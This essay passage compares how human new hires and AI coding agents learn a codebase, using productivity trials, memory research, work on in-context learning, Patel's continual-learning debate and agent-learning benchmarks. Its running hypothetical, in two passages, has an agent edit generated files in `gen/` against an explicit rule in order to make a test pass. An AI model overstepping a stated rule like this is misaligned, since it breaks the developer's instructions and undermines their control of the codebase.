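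A new hire can be slow to start, as one account on Microsoft's developer site shows. A week before joining, the writer had been producing about 2,000 lines of code a day. In the first week at Microsoft, the writer produced about ten lines, which did not compile, and setting up the tools and permissions took a couple of weeks. The writer blamed a large, mature codebase with much of its information locked in "tribal knowledge". A coding agent can start faster, reading a good part of the documentation and making a plausible change within minutes, though it may need to do the same reading again the next day.

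In *Developer Fluency* (2010), Zhou and Mockus used project records instead of observation to measure the later stages of how developers learn a project. The number of tasks a developer finished per month levelled off within a few months in three small and medium projects, and took up to a year to do so in a large one. After they adjusted for task difficulty, productivity did not level off during the three years they measured. Developers also moved steadily towards more central tasks, meaning those that mattered more to customers, affected more of the system or involved more of the team.

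In their later paper, Zhou and Mockus summarise this as three years to become fluent at central tasks in a big project. The measurements covered only three years and the line was still rising, so the figure does not mark the point where learning stops. Some of the rise may also come from weaker developers leaving, since the records of later years contain only those who stayed. Zhou and Mockus warn that such relationships often weaken or disappear as researchers collect more data. The difference between the two measures still makes sense, because a newcomer can close simple tickets at the normal rate after a few months but takes much longer to earn colleagues' trust with the database.

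### Experienced developers and the AI tools of 2025

In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that gave some idea of how useful years of familiarity with a codebase were compared with the AI tools of the time. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their repositories for five years on average and made about 1,500 commits each. The repositories averaged more than a million lines of code.

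The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most of those who used it worked in Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was available, the tasks took 19 per cent longer. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still thought it had shortened them by 20 per cent.

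The slowdown was larger on types of task that the developers knew well and on tasks that they could do from memory. Becker and colleagues report that developers often complained that the AI lacked tacit knowledge. One said that it behaved like a new contributor and chose the wrong place to make edits. Another knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, and found such knowledge very hard to convey to the model. But Cursor also found a helper function that one developer had not known existed in their own project.

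Missing tacit knowledge was only one of five likely causes. The others were the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the repositories, the developers' overoptimism about AI, and the AI's unreliable output, less than 44 per cent of which they accepted. The researchers caution against relying on any single cause, because the trial was too small to test them separately. The evidence that missing tacit knowledge was a cause therefore comes mostly from what the developers said, and they misjudged how much the tools helped them.

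The 19 per cent is now history. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned for the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial probably understates the benefit. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement but thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026.

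Later figures are higher. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR warns that such estimates may be too high because developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed so badly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids self-reports by randomly assigning people to one of two models and giving everyone the same script to speed up. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The study compares two models on a set task, so it provides little evidence about work in a codebase that someone has known for years.

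In all of these studies, a person could supply what the model lacked, so a faster pair need not mean that the model has acquired the person's knowledge. Tests of agents working alone give a rough idea of the remaining gap. According to METR's *Notes*, as of March 2026, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes by recent agents that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Some of those changes presumably had ordinary faults that the tests missed. The agents also had no chance to respond to feedback, and a new hire's first submission often needs revision too.

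### What people forget

The classic measurements of forgetting come from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 published experiments in learning lists of nonsense syllables, with Ebbinghaus as the only subject. Ebbinghaus relearned each list after a delay and calculated

savings = (L − R) / L

where L is the time the list first took to learn and R is the time it took to relearn. Savings were 58 per cent after 20 minutes, 34 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after a month. Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment, again with one person, and obtained a similar curve. Most of the loss comes early, and the rest fades slowly. Nonsense syllables are a hard case, however, and an engineer should remember a meaningful rule about migrations much better.

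Use slows the loss. In ACT-R, how easily a person can recall a fact depends on its activation,

A = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

where each t is the time since one occasion on which the person met or used the fact, and d is usually 0.5. A rule that the new hire heard once, 30 days ago, gives a sum of 0.18. If the new hire also used it 20, 10, 5 and 1 days ago, the sum is 2.17, or twelve times as much. Recalling something seems to help more than hearing it again. Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students either reread a passage or try to recall it, and a week later the rereaders remembered 42 per cent of it and the others 56 per cent.

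By this reasoning, a new hire should retain the rule about the formatter, because every commit is another occasion to recall it. They are more likely to forget the rule about asking before deleting a migration, since they might go months without wanting to delete one. When they do want to, they have to rely on prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when the time comes. A person may be able to recite the rule if asked and still not think of it when about to delete the file. Einstein and McDaniel (1990) distinguished intentions tied to an event from those tied to a time, and later work has generally found the first kind easier to remember, since the event can serve as a reminder. Deleting a migration is such an event, but it may be a weak reminder because it looks like many other deletions.

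Trained professionals also forget to do things they intended to do. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) found 75 incident reports from airline crews that described a memory lapse, and in 74 of them somebody had forgotten to carry out an intention. Interruptions are a common cause. When Dodhia and Dismukes (2009) interrupted people in the middle of a set of questions, the participants forgot to return to it about half the time, despite instructions to do so. They returned far more often when a message marked the end of the interruption. Programmers who do return need time to find their place. Parnin and Rugaber (2011) studied 10,000 recorded programming sessions and found that programmers made an edit within the first minute in only about one in ten.

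People also break rules they remember. Erasmus and colleagues (2010) reviewed 96 studies of hand hygiene in hospitals, where staff know the rule, the reason for it and the possible consequences, and found median compliance of 40 per cent. A new hire with a deadline might edit `gen/` for much the same reason as the agent did, to make the test pass, so it would be unfair to compare the agent with an engineer who never needs a second reminder.

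Some remedies are similar. People carry out intentions more reliably when they plan them in the form "if this happens, I will do that". Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) found a medium to large benefit across 94 tests. Pilots use checklists, and software teams use scripts that reject unformatted code no matter who wrote it.

### What one correction can do

Suppose the new hire edits a file in `gen/` anyway, and a colleague notices during code review. The colleague explains that the generator overwrites the folder at every build, so the type has to be changed in the schema, and that somebody lost a day's work in March by editing the folder directly. The new hire had already heard the rule and now knows the reason for it.

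Knowing the reason for a rule lets an engineer apply it to cases its wording does not cover. The new hire can now guess that another folder of generated files needs the same care, and that the rule will no longer apply if the team stops using the generator. The reason also makes the rule easier to remember. Bransford and Johnson (1972) read people a vague passage about a household procedure. People who were told beforehand that it was about washing clothes recalled twice as much as those who were not told. Learning the topic afterwards made no difference. If reasons for rules work in the same way, it is best to give the reason along with the rule. The developer could have given the agent the same explanation in another thirty tokens, and the agent could have used it for as long as it stayed in the context.

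Making a mistake may help the new hire remember the correction. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in their answers, and then gave them the right answers. On a later test, people were more likely to correct the errors they had been most confident about, perhaps because the surprise held their attention. A new hire who was sure the edit was harmless may therefore remember the correction better than one who had doubts.

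The new hire also has a reputation to protect. Breaking the rule again would annoy a colleague who has already explained it, and the team might wait longer before letting the new hire approve changes alone. This gives the new hire a motive to write the rule down or check before editing, which hearing it again might not. But fear of a bad reaction can also discourage people from admitting mistakes. Edmondson (1996) studied hospital units and found that those whose nurse managers were more open about errors had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. A new hire whose colleagues react harshly may take more care with `gen/`, or may stop mentioning edits to it.

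## Is learning from the prompt a kind of learning?

The agent can also change its behaviour after a single correction and pick up conventions that nobody has explained to it, all while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. It does much of what people expect of learning, since the agent takes in new information quickly and can often draw conclusions from it. But the learning lasts only as long as the text stays in the context, and it doesn't build up into a skill.

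### Five file names

In-context learning is a change in a model's output that comes from adding text, C, to its context while the weights θ stay the same:

P(y | x ; θ) → P(y | C, x ; θ)

Here x is the request and y is the answer. Fine-tuning leaves the context alone and changes the weights to θ′:

P(y | x ; θ) → P(y | x ; θ′)

Suppose the developer's repository contains five migrations:

```
0041_add__customer_email.sql
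0042_drop__order_fax.sql
0043_add__invoice_currency.sql
0044_rename__supplier_vat.sql
0045_drop__customer_title.sql
```

A developer asks a coding agent for a migration that removes suppliers' phone numbers. The agent lists the migrations folder, which contains five files, and calls its new file `0046_drop__supplier_phone.sql`. Nobody told it to write a number, a verb, two underscores, a table and a column. Without the five existing file names in its context, the same model would probably have chosen something more common, such as `remove_phone_from_suppliers.sql`.

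The agent may have learned a new rule from the names, or it may only have used them to select one of many schemes it had learned in training. Experiments on other tasks suggest that both happen. Min and colleagues (2022) found that replacing the answers in a prompt's examples with random ones barely hurt models' performance on many classification tasks, so the examples mostly conveyed the kind of task and the format. Wei and colleagues (2023) consistently swapped the labels, such as by marking positive reviews as negative. Small models mostly kept giving the original labels, but large ones could follow the swap, even though it contradicted what they had learned in training.

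The definition covers instructions as well as examples, so it is also in-context learning when the agent stays out of `gen/` because the developer told it to.

### How attention can imitate training

Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In some simple cases, attention can produce the same answer as a step of gradient descent without changing any weights.

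Take a model with a single weight, ω, that predicts y as ωx. After some examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), one step of gradient descent changes the weight to

ω′ = ω − η Σ (ωxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

where η sets the size of the step. The updated model's prediction for a new input x is then

ω′x = ωx + η Σ (yᵢ − ωxᵢ)(xᵢx)

Each example contributes its error, yᵢ − ωxᵢ, multiplied by xᵢx, which measures how well its input matches the new one. An attention head without the softmax function computes the same kind of sum, multiplying a key by a query and using the result to weight a value. With ω = 0, η = 0.1 and the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), one step of training raises ω to 1, so the prediction for x = 3 rises from 0 to 3 (the correct answer is 6). The attention sum, 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), also gives 3, without changing ω from 0.

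In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent using the examples in its prompt. They also found that small models trained on linear regression problems often learned something close to this solution.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, removed the restriction to simplified attention. In a standard model, an attention layer passes its output to a small network, which first multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the attention output for the current token without the context, and a + δ the output with it. As long as a is not zero, this change to the weights has exactly the same effect as the context:

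ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying (W + ΔW) by a gives Wa + Wδ, which is what the unchanged network computes when it has the context. In a ten-layer model trained to fit straight-line relationships, the two computations agreed to within about a millionth. Ordinary training of the network's weights on the same examples reduced the error at a similar rate and changed the weights in similar directions.

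This gives in-context learning a limited resemblance to a brief fine-tuning run. The change ΔW depends on a, so it differs for every token the model writes, and the model never computes or stores it. Dherin and colleagues conclude that no fixed change to the weights can generally replace a context exactly, though in a one-layer model they could find an approximate replacement by averaging over many inputs.

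The formula also holds for a model with random weights and for a prompt that contains no task, where there is nothing to learn. The researchers acknowledge that any series of changes to W can be described as gradient descent with a suitably chosen error measure. Their evidence of real learning therefore comes from the experiments, which all used the straight-line problems. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to other token positions but tests it on the same kind of problem. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in a real language model and found that the two behaved differently, for example in how much the order of the examples mattered.

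### Where the knowledge is kept

In a new session, the agent has to list the folder and work out the naming scheme again, whereas a change to the weights would last through every later session for everyone who uses those weights.

A token in the context also takes up far more memory than a token of training data. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel puts the difference at a factor of 35 million for Llama 3 70B. Each token in the context adds 320 kilobytes to the cache of intermediate values, while training compressed 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or about 0.075 bits per token.

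That factor measures storage, not how much the model has learned. A thirty-token rule takes up almost 10 megabytes of the cache but contains no more information than it does on paper. The comparison still shows why a model can quote its context word for word but not most of its training data. To fit so much text into so few weights, training has to keep what many documents have in common, as the neocortex keeps what many episodes have in common.

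Some compression also happens in context. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) found that a model summarizes a set of examples of a task in one list of numbers inside the network. When they inserted that list into the model as it processed a new question without the examples, the model could still do the task. The agent may form a similar summary of the naming scheme, but does not keep it for the next session.

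### The same facts, learned in two ways

The best direct comparison found that knowledge in the weights was less flexible than knowledge in the context, though one might expect the opposite because training compresses so much. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its context, then tested it on the same questions. They used invented facts, and mostly invented words, so that the model could not already know the answers.

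One set of sentences described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. For celebrities whose names had always come before their descriptions, the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was right almost every time when the sentences were in context. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong. It did worse than guessing because it tended to pick names that had come after a description in training. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

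The advantage of context was large when the model had to combine two statements into a conclusion, and smaller but still noticeable when it had to reverse comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". On 2,200 short articles about an invented hierarchy of animals and objects, context did moderately better overall, but it barely helped when the articles gave only one fact about a category.

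In a codebase, the direction in which a fact is stated can matter a great deal. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on a document that states that the nightly export reads the table `invoices_old`. A developer who later asks what would break if a migration deleted `invoices_old` needs that fact in reverse, from the table to the export. A model with the document in its context would probably mention the export, but the fine-tuned model might not.

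The cause seems to be how training presents the facts, rather than a limit on what weights can hold. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents in context and write out what followed from them, including the reversed statements. Fine-tuning on both the documents and these conclusions worked much better than fine-tuning on the documents alone, and in many cases better than putting the documents in context.

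These results come from one version of one model family, released in 2024. The invented words may have hurt the model's performance in context, so the advantage of learning in context could be larger with real words. But for the largest sets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context, because longer contexts caused interference. Mosbach and colleagues (2023) found the two methods more alike on ordinary classification tasks. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares them on formal languages, where exact rules determine which strings of symbols are valid.

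### Patel's argument and the replies

People who disagree about whether models need to learn on the job often accept the same facts about in-context learning. In the June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel describes writing with a model that makes bad suggestions for the first few paragraphs. After Patel rewrites a paragraph and explains the problem, the suggestions improve, but the model loses what it picked up about Patel's style when the session ends. Patel's argument depends on how this loss affects the model's usefulness.

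The premise is that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make many small improvements. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel replies that it would not be worth building one training process for the way a laboratory prepares its slides and another for its next small task, whereas a person learns such things from a few remarks.

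In a comment on the June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that confusion and poor planning usually held models back, rather than a failure to learn on the job. Greenblatt used these problems to explain why models doing software work could not match a person who had three hours. The objection was good in mid-2025, but it has weakened as agents have become better at long tasks. When an agent rarely gets confused, a larger share of its failures will come from a lack of local knowledge, such as which customer never upgraded.

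Patel's next premise is that models cannot improve in this way, however carefully a user writes the prompt. Patel compares it to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending them away and writing notes for the next student. No student would learn to play that way. The comparison works better for knowledge that is hard to write down, such as a physical skill, than for a naming scheme, which fits in one line of notes. Working in a codebase takes both kinds of knowledge. The next student also gets only the notes, whereas a harness can give a new session the full transcript of the last one, if it fits in the context window.

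Greenblatt accepted that models learned badly on the job but thought they differed from people in degree, not in kind. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts, could do the same. Models judged their own work less reliably and learned less from each attempt, but they were improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that fairly simple fine-tuning would solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that no company had made it an easy feature to use.

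Patel concluded from these premises that, if progress stopped, the models of 2025 would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar employment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, replied that models without continual learning would still have "a transformational impact". On this view, companies can reorganise work around what the models do well instead of waiting for a model that fits into an employee's job. The two positions are closer than they sound, because losing a fifth of office jobs would be consistent with Patel's estimate and most people would still call it a transformation.

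### Would a long enough context do?

Others accept that useful work requires learning but doubt that the weights have to change. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and stored memories can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Amodei's view that the problem is easier than it looks supports this position only loosely, since he doesn't describe a method in the August 2025 remark quoted in Transformer.

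Patel's 2026 essay makes a good case for relying on context before arguing against it. If employees take six months to become productive, a model could keep a record of those six months in its context. At perhaps 200,000 tokens a day, 125 working days come to 25 million tokens, about 25 times today's largest common context windows. Llama 3 70B would need 8 terabytes of cache for that much text. Newer designs need far less memory per token, so size alone may not be a lasting obstacle.

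A harder problem is that the model might not use the text well. Amodei told Patel that models may get worse at long contexts if developers train them on shorter ones. Most of the six months of text would also be test results and dead ends, and the model would have to find a rule from the first week among them. A person who has worked somewhere for six months has forgotten nearly all of those details and kept the useful part. Patel thinks this forgetting helps people generalise.

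A more theoretical objection is that a model trained to imitate people cannot acquire their ability to learn. For example, a program might start by playing a video game at random and improve over a million rounds by changing its own weights. Suppose a language model is trained on a record of the whole process, and its developers then fix its weights and ask it to continue as the program would, starting from random play. The model would have to reproduce the effect of a million changes while its own weights stayed the same. The work on gradient descent makes it plausible that a model can imitate a few steps of learning in context, but gives no reason to think it can imitate a million.

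This argument is strongest for knowledge unlike anything in the training data. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a similar point more cautiously, suggesting that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has. Recombination may be enough for the developer, since a new codebase is mostly familiar ideas in an unfamiliar arrangement. The objection also doesn't apply to a system that works something out in context and then trains its weights on the result.

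### What Patel changed in November 2026

In December 2025 Patel considered the common reply that models might automate AI research even if they can't learn on the job, and that the automated researchers could then solve the problem. Patel found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability. On this view, models would have to be able to learn on the job before they could automate AI research.

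Patel has now given up that premise. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, mainly because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits these systems as mathematics does, because much of it consists of trying many ideas and measuring the results, for instance by testing how well a model predicts text held back from its training.

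Patel's premises about people and current models have not changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, Patel maintains that models lack basic learning abilities, that this makes them less productive, and that a system capable of solving a Millennium Prize problem still can't work as Patel's video editor. But Patel now expects a different order of events, and therefore a different date. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any office job as easily as a person does. Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

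The new argument needs a way to measure progress in learning itself. One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that defining a good measure is most of the work. Patel suggested testing how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, which measures learning. But a game shows the score immediately, whereas it may take months for anyone to discover that deleting a migration was a mistake.

Some people had expected this order of events from the start. Replying to the June 2025 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 50% chance that AI would learn flexibly by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the recent shift towards earlier dates is broadly right but in many cases overdue, and puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

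This suggests that an agent that retains nothing from one day to the next can still do very valuable work when the problem is well defined and the answer is easy to check. It doesn't improve the memory of the developer's agent.

### Amnesia and working memory

Writers often compare a language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. Transformer uses the example of the film *Memento*, whose hero tattoos clues on his body because he can't remember what he has found out. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* calls the model's condition an extreme version of anterograde amnesia. The comparison fits a model that starts a new session with no memory of the last one, and it also explains why notes help.

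A model is worse off than the patient H.M. in one respect, because he still improved at mirror drawing with practice, while the agent gains no such skill from its earlier sessions. In other respects it is much better off. It can work from hundreds of pages at a time, and the developer can restore Monday's whole transcript word for word by reopening that session instead of starting a new one, which no one can do for a patient's memories. Whether the agent starts Tuesday with nothing therefore depends partly on how the harness is set up.

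The comparison to amnesia also leads people to expect the wrong failures. It suggests that a model remembers everything until the session ends and then loses it all, but the agent edited `gen/` at noon on Monday while the rule against doing so was still in its context.

Working memory, the other common comparison, is closer to what happens within a session, because it holds information that is available now and may soon be gone. But a person can hold only about four chunks in working memory, by the psychologist Nelson Cowan's estimate, and is actively using most of them. A context can hold a million tokens, most of which have little effect on the next token. A colleague who has a rule in working memory is thinking about it, but when a rule is in an agent's context, the developer knows only that the agent could use it.

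## Do agents get better with experience on the same job?

Agents now improve with practice on some jobs. In mid-2026, the best system in a test of six kinds of work achieved about a quarter of the theoretically possible improvement, and leading models made no progress over 30 rounds of a board game. Later that year, three newer models improved at that game almost as much as people do. The models' weights stayed fixed in these tests, so any improvement came from text that the harness kept for them.

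### Why a good score is not enough

Suppose the developer keeps one session open for three weeks, and the agent's time on a typical ticket falls from 40 minutes in the first week to 25 in the third. The agent may have learned the codebase, or the later tickets may have been easier. Another agent might be fast from the first day and learn nothing. To find out whether the experience helped, the developer can give the third week's tickets to the same agent with an empty context and compare the times, which isn't possible with a new hire.

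Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a test around this comparison. An agent works through a series of related problems and keeps its experience from one to the next. The same agent also attempts each problem from a fresh start. The gain is

gain = (E − F) / (M − F)

where E is the average score with experience, F is the average score from a fresh start, and M is the highest possible score. The bottom of the fraction is the room left for improvement, so the measure doesn't penalise an agent that starts out well and has less to learn.

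In the test's coding task, an agent that fixes a bug scores

1 − (steps − 1) / 40

and an agent that fails scores zero. Suppose an agent needs 21 steps from a fresh start and 11 with experience. Its score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which is half of the available room, so its gain is 50 per cent. A stronger agent that needs 9 steps either way scores 0.8 both times. It is the better agent to hire for a day, but its gain is zero. The gain can also be negative, if experience misleads the agent.

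Even a perfect learner could not reach 100 per cent. A perfect score in the coding task requires fixing every bug in one step, including the first, and in another task the agent would have to report radio transmitters that have hardly broadcast yet. A gain of 25 per cent is therefore better than it sounds, but it's hard to say how much better without human results for comparison. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the test, says on its *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard that work on human results for some of the tasks is under way.

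### Six kinds of work

Each task contains a pattern that the agent can discover only by doing the work. Two or three specialists in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help. The best system was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context. The last column is calculated from the totals that Asawa and colleagues report for that system.

| Task | Problems | What the agent could learn | Gain |
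|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How demand grows by product and city | 71% |
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | What the obscure table and column names mean | 25% |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which transmitters exist, even when silent | 24% |
| Fixing bugs | 19 | Where things are in the code and how to test them | 23% |
| Estimating patients' survival | 20 | Which traits matter across several studies | 7% |
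| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed habits of each opponent | 3% |

The average is 25.4 per cent, but almost half of that comes from the sales task. The average over the other five tasks is about 16 per cent. The sales task is also the one where agents could most easily preserve what they gained from experience, because their workspace carried over from year to year, including any data, code and trained forecasting models they had saved.

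In poker, experience sometimes made results worse. One opponent calls every bet and never bluffs, which a human player would notice and exploit within an evening. Against this opponent, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the game's unit of betting) over 120 hands when it started each hand fresh, but only 115 when it kept a notepad between hands. A plausible explanation is that it drew firm conclusions from a few hands and acted on them, but the totals alone aren't enough to confirm this.

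### Keeping everything or keeping notes

The researchers compared several ways of carrying experience forward. The simplest kept the whole conversation in the context for as long as it fitted. Another gave the model a notepad to update at each turn. A memory system called Mem0 extracted facts and supplied the ten most relevant at each step, while ACE kept a playbook of lessons and revised it after each problem. Claude Code and Codex kept one long conversation and compacted it when it grew too large.

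| Model | What carries over | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code's compacted history | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex's compacted history | 14.6% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $63 |
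| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14 |

No memory system clearly beat keeping the full history, and ACE cost over three times as much for a much smaller gain. Asawa and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that full history works better than systems built for memory. For the two models in the table, that is true of ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched full history with GPT-5.4, and the full-history figure for that model has a margin of error of nine points either way. Snorkel AI's slightly revised figures now put Mem0 a little ahead with GPT-5.4, at 22.4 against 18.9 per cent. With a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than full history, at 9.4 against 6.2 per cent.

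The comparison also favors keeping the full history, because the tasks are fairly short. A series of 12 to 120 problems mostly fits in a large context window, but six months of work would not, so the developer would have to choose what to keep. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed the original twelve systems. None of them uses a model from the second half of the year or learns by changing its weights.

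### Nineteen bug fixes

The coding task comes closest to the developer's situation. The agent works through 19 real bugs from two open-source Python projects, first nine from tablib, which handles tables of data, then ten from tenacity, which retries failed operations. The bugs in each project date from the same year or so, and the researchers left out trivial fixes. For each bug, the agent gets a fresh copy of the code as it was at the time. It has up to 40 steps to investigate with shell commands and submit a patch, which has to pass tests the agent can't see.

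Bugs in the same project often involve the same few files. By the fourth tablib bug, an agent that learns should know that most of the project's logic is in `tablib/core.py`, which test file covers it and how to run the tests, so it should need fewer steps to find the relevant code. When it switches to the tenacity project, it has to set those details aside but keep its general approach to debugging.

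Asawa and colleagues describe the best overall system's gain on this task as minimal, because its learning curves with and without experience largely overlap. But its total gain over the 19 bugs was 2.7 points, or 23 per cent of the room for improvement. If it solved the same bugs with and without experience, it would have saved between five and six steps on each. Across all twelve systems, total changes ranged from a gain of 3.0 points to a loss of 1.6, and four systems did worse with experience.

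None of these figures is very reliable. The researchers ran each system five times with experience but only once from a fresh start, and their margins of error leave out the uncertainty in that single run. GPT-5.4's fresh-start total ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 points across the five set-ups that used it. Some of that spread may be due to differences between the set-ups, but it is larger than most of the gains. The task therefore gives only weak evidence for or against learning.

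It does show why score and learning need separate measures. ACE had the highest score, 11.6 points, but would have scored 10.0 without any experience. Mem0 scored half a point less than ACE but gained nearly twice as much from experience.

The agents may also have had less to learn than the researchers intended. Both projects are public, so the models may have known something about them from training, which would be impossible with the developer's private repository. Nine or ten bugs are a few weeks' work for a new hire, whereas Zhou and Mockus found that new developers' output kept rising for several months. The score measures only steps and passed tests, so an agent that learned not to edit generated files would get no credit unless a test checked for it.

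A developer could run a better version themselves, using a dozen closed tickets and the code as it was before each fix. In one set of sessions, the agent would start each ticket afresh. In the other, it could still read its work on the earlier tickets. Because individual runs vary so much, the developer would need to repeat each set several times, and to record broken rules as well as time taken.

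### Beliefs that outlive the facts

Asawa and colleagues found that the agents often formed a wrong belief in the first few problems and kept acting on it, even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. This is especially harmful in the database task, because a migration changes part of the database halfway through. In the 20 questions before the migration, the agent can work out that the table `g2_reviews` holds reviews of electronics and that electronics prices are in cents while the others are in dollars.

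Some of the changes are hard to notice. Electronics prices move to a new column, but the old column remains with out-of-date figures, so a query that worked on question 15 still runs on question 25 and returns a believable number. Another new column has values in only 70 per cent of its rows. An agent with no memory would have to look at the tables again and might spot a new column, while an agent that trusts its earlier findings has no reason to check.

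The developer's agent could have the same problem if the team replaced the generator and the files in `gen/` became ordinary code. If its session still contained "never edit `gen/`", the agent would still avoid editing those files. The new hire might make that mistake too, but colleagues would probably mention the change.

Agents can also give up a sound belief too quickly. In the sales task, one agent scored 0.945, decided it had predicted too many sales in New York, and forecast that a line of king-size bed frames would sell about 230 a year for five years. Its next score was 0.936. It then decided it had predicted too few, and its new forecast for the same bed frames rose from 321 to 580. Both scores were good and nearly the same, and each combined 75 predictions, so they were very weak evidence about bed frames in New York.

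In the survival task, one agent failed to use information it already had. Each medical study recorded only some of the patients' traits, so the agent had to fill the gaps from earlier studies. The fifteenth of the 20 studies lacked the traits that defined 28 of the 36 groups. The agent decided that those groups belonged to some other study, gave all 28 the same three survival figures without going back to the earlier studies, and scored close to zero.

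Researchers call this a trade-off between plasticity (learning new lessons) and stability (keeping old ones). Asawa and colleagues measured it by dividing each task into phases, with a new phase starting when, for example, the poker opponent changed or the database was migrated. They counted gains on the first problem of a phase as stability, because the agent had only older experience to use. They counted gains on later problems as plasticity, because the agent had already received feedback from the new phase.

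Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Full history and Claude Code adapted fastest. GPT-5.4 carried over almost nothing from one phase to the next with either full history or ACE, so most of its gains came from relearning each phase. These comparisons are rough because the stability figure for poker, for example, depends on only five of the 120 hands.

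### Thirty rounds of a board game

The research group Epoch AI chose a narrower test, in which an agent repeats one unfamiliar task, the opening part of the card game *Earthborne Rangers*. The game is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it, needs little spatial reasoning, and takes an experienced player two to four hours. The score is how many of the 21 objectives the agent completes.

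Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reports the first results of a test in which agents played the same game 10 or 30 times. The agents had the rulebook, a map and a way to look up cards. They could take notes, and they knew that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat, far below an expert player's score of 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

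Much of the problem was basic tactics. When a character in the game suffers fatigue, the player loses cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and can play about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards per round and lasts about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards per round and lasted fewer than eight rounds, because for as long as they played, they kept rushing towards objectives without first dealing with the animals and obstacles that were wearing them down.

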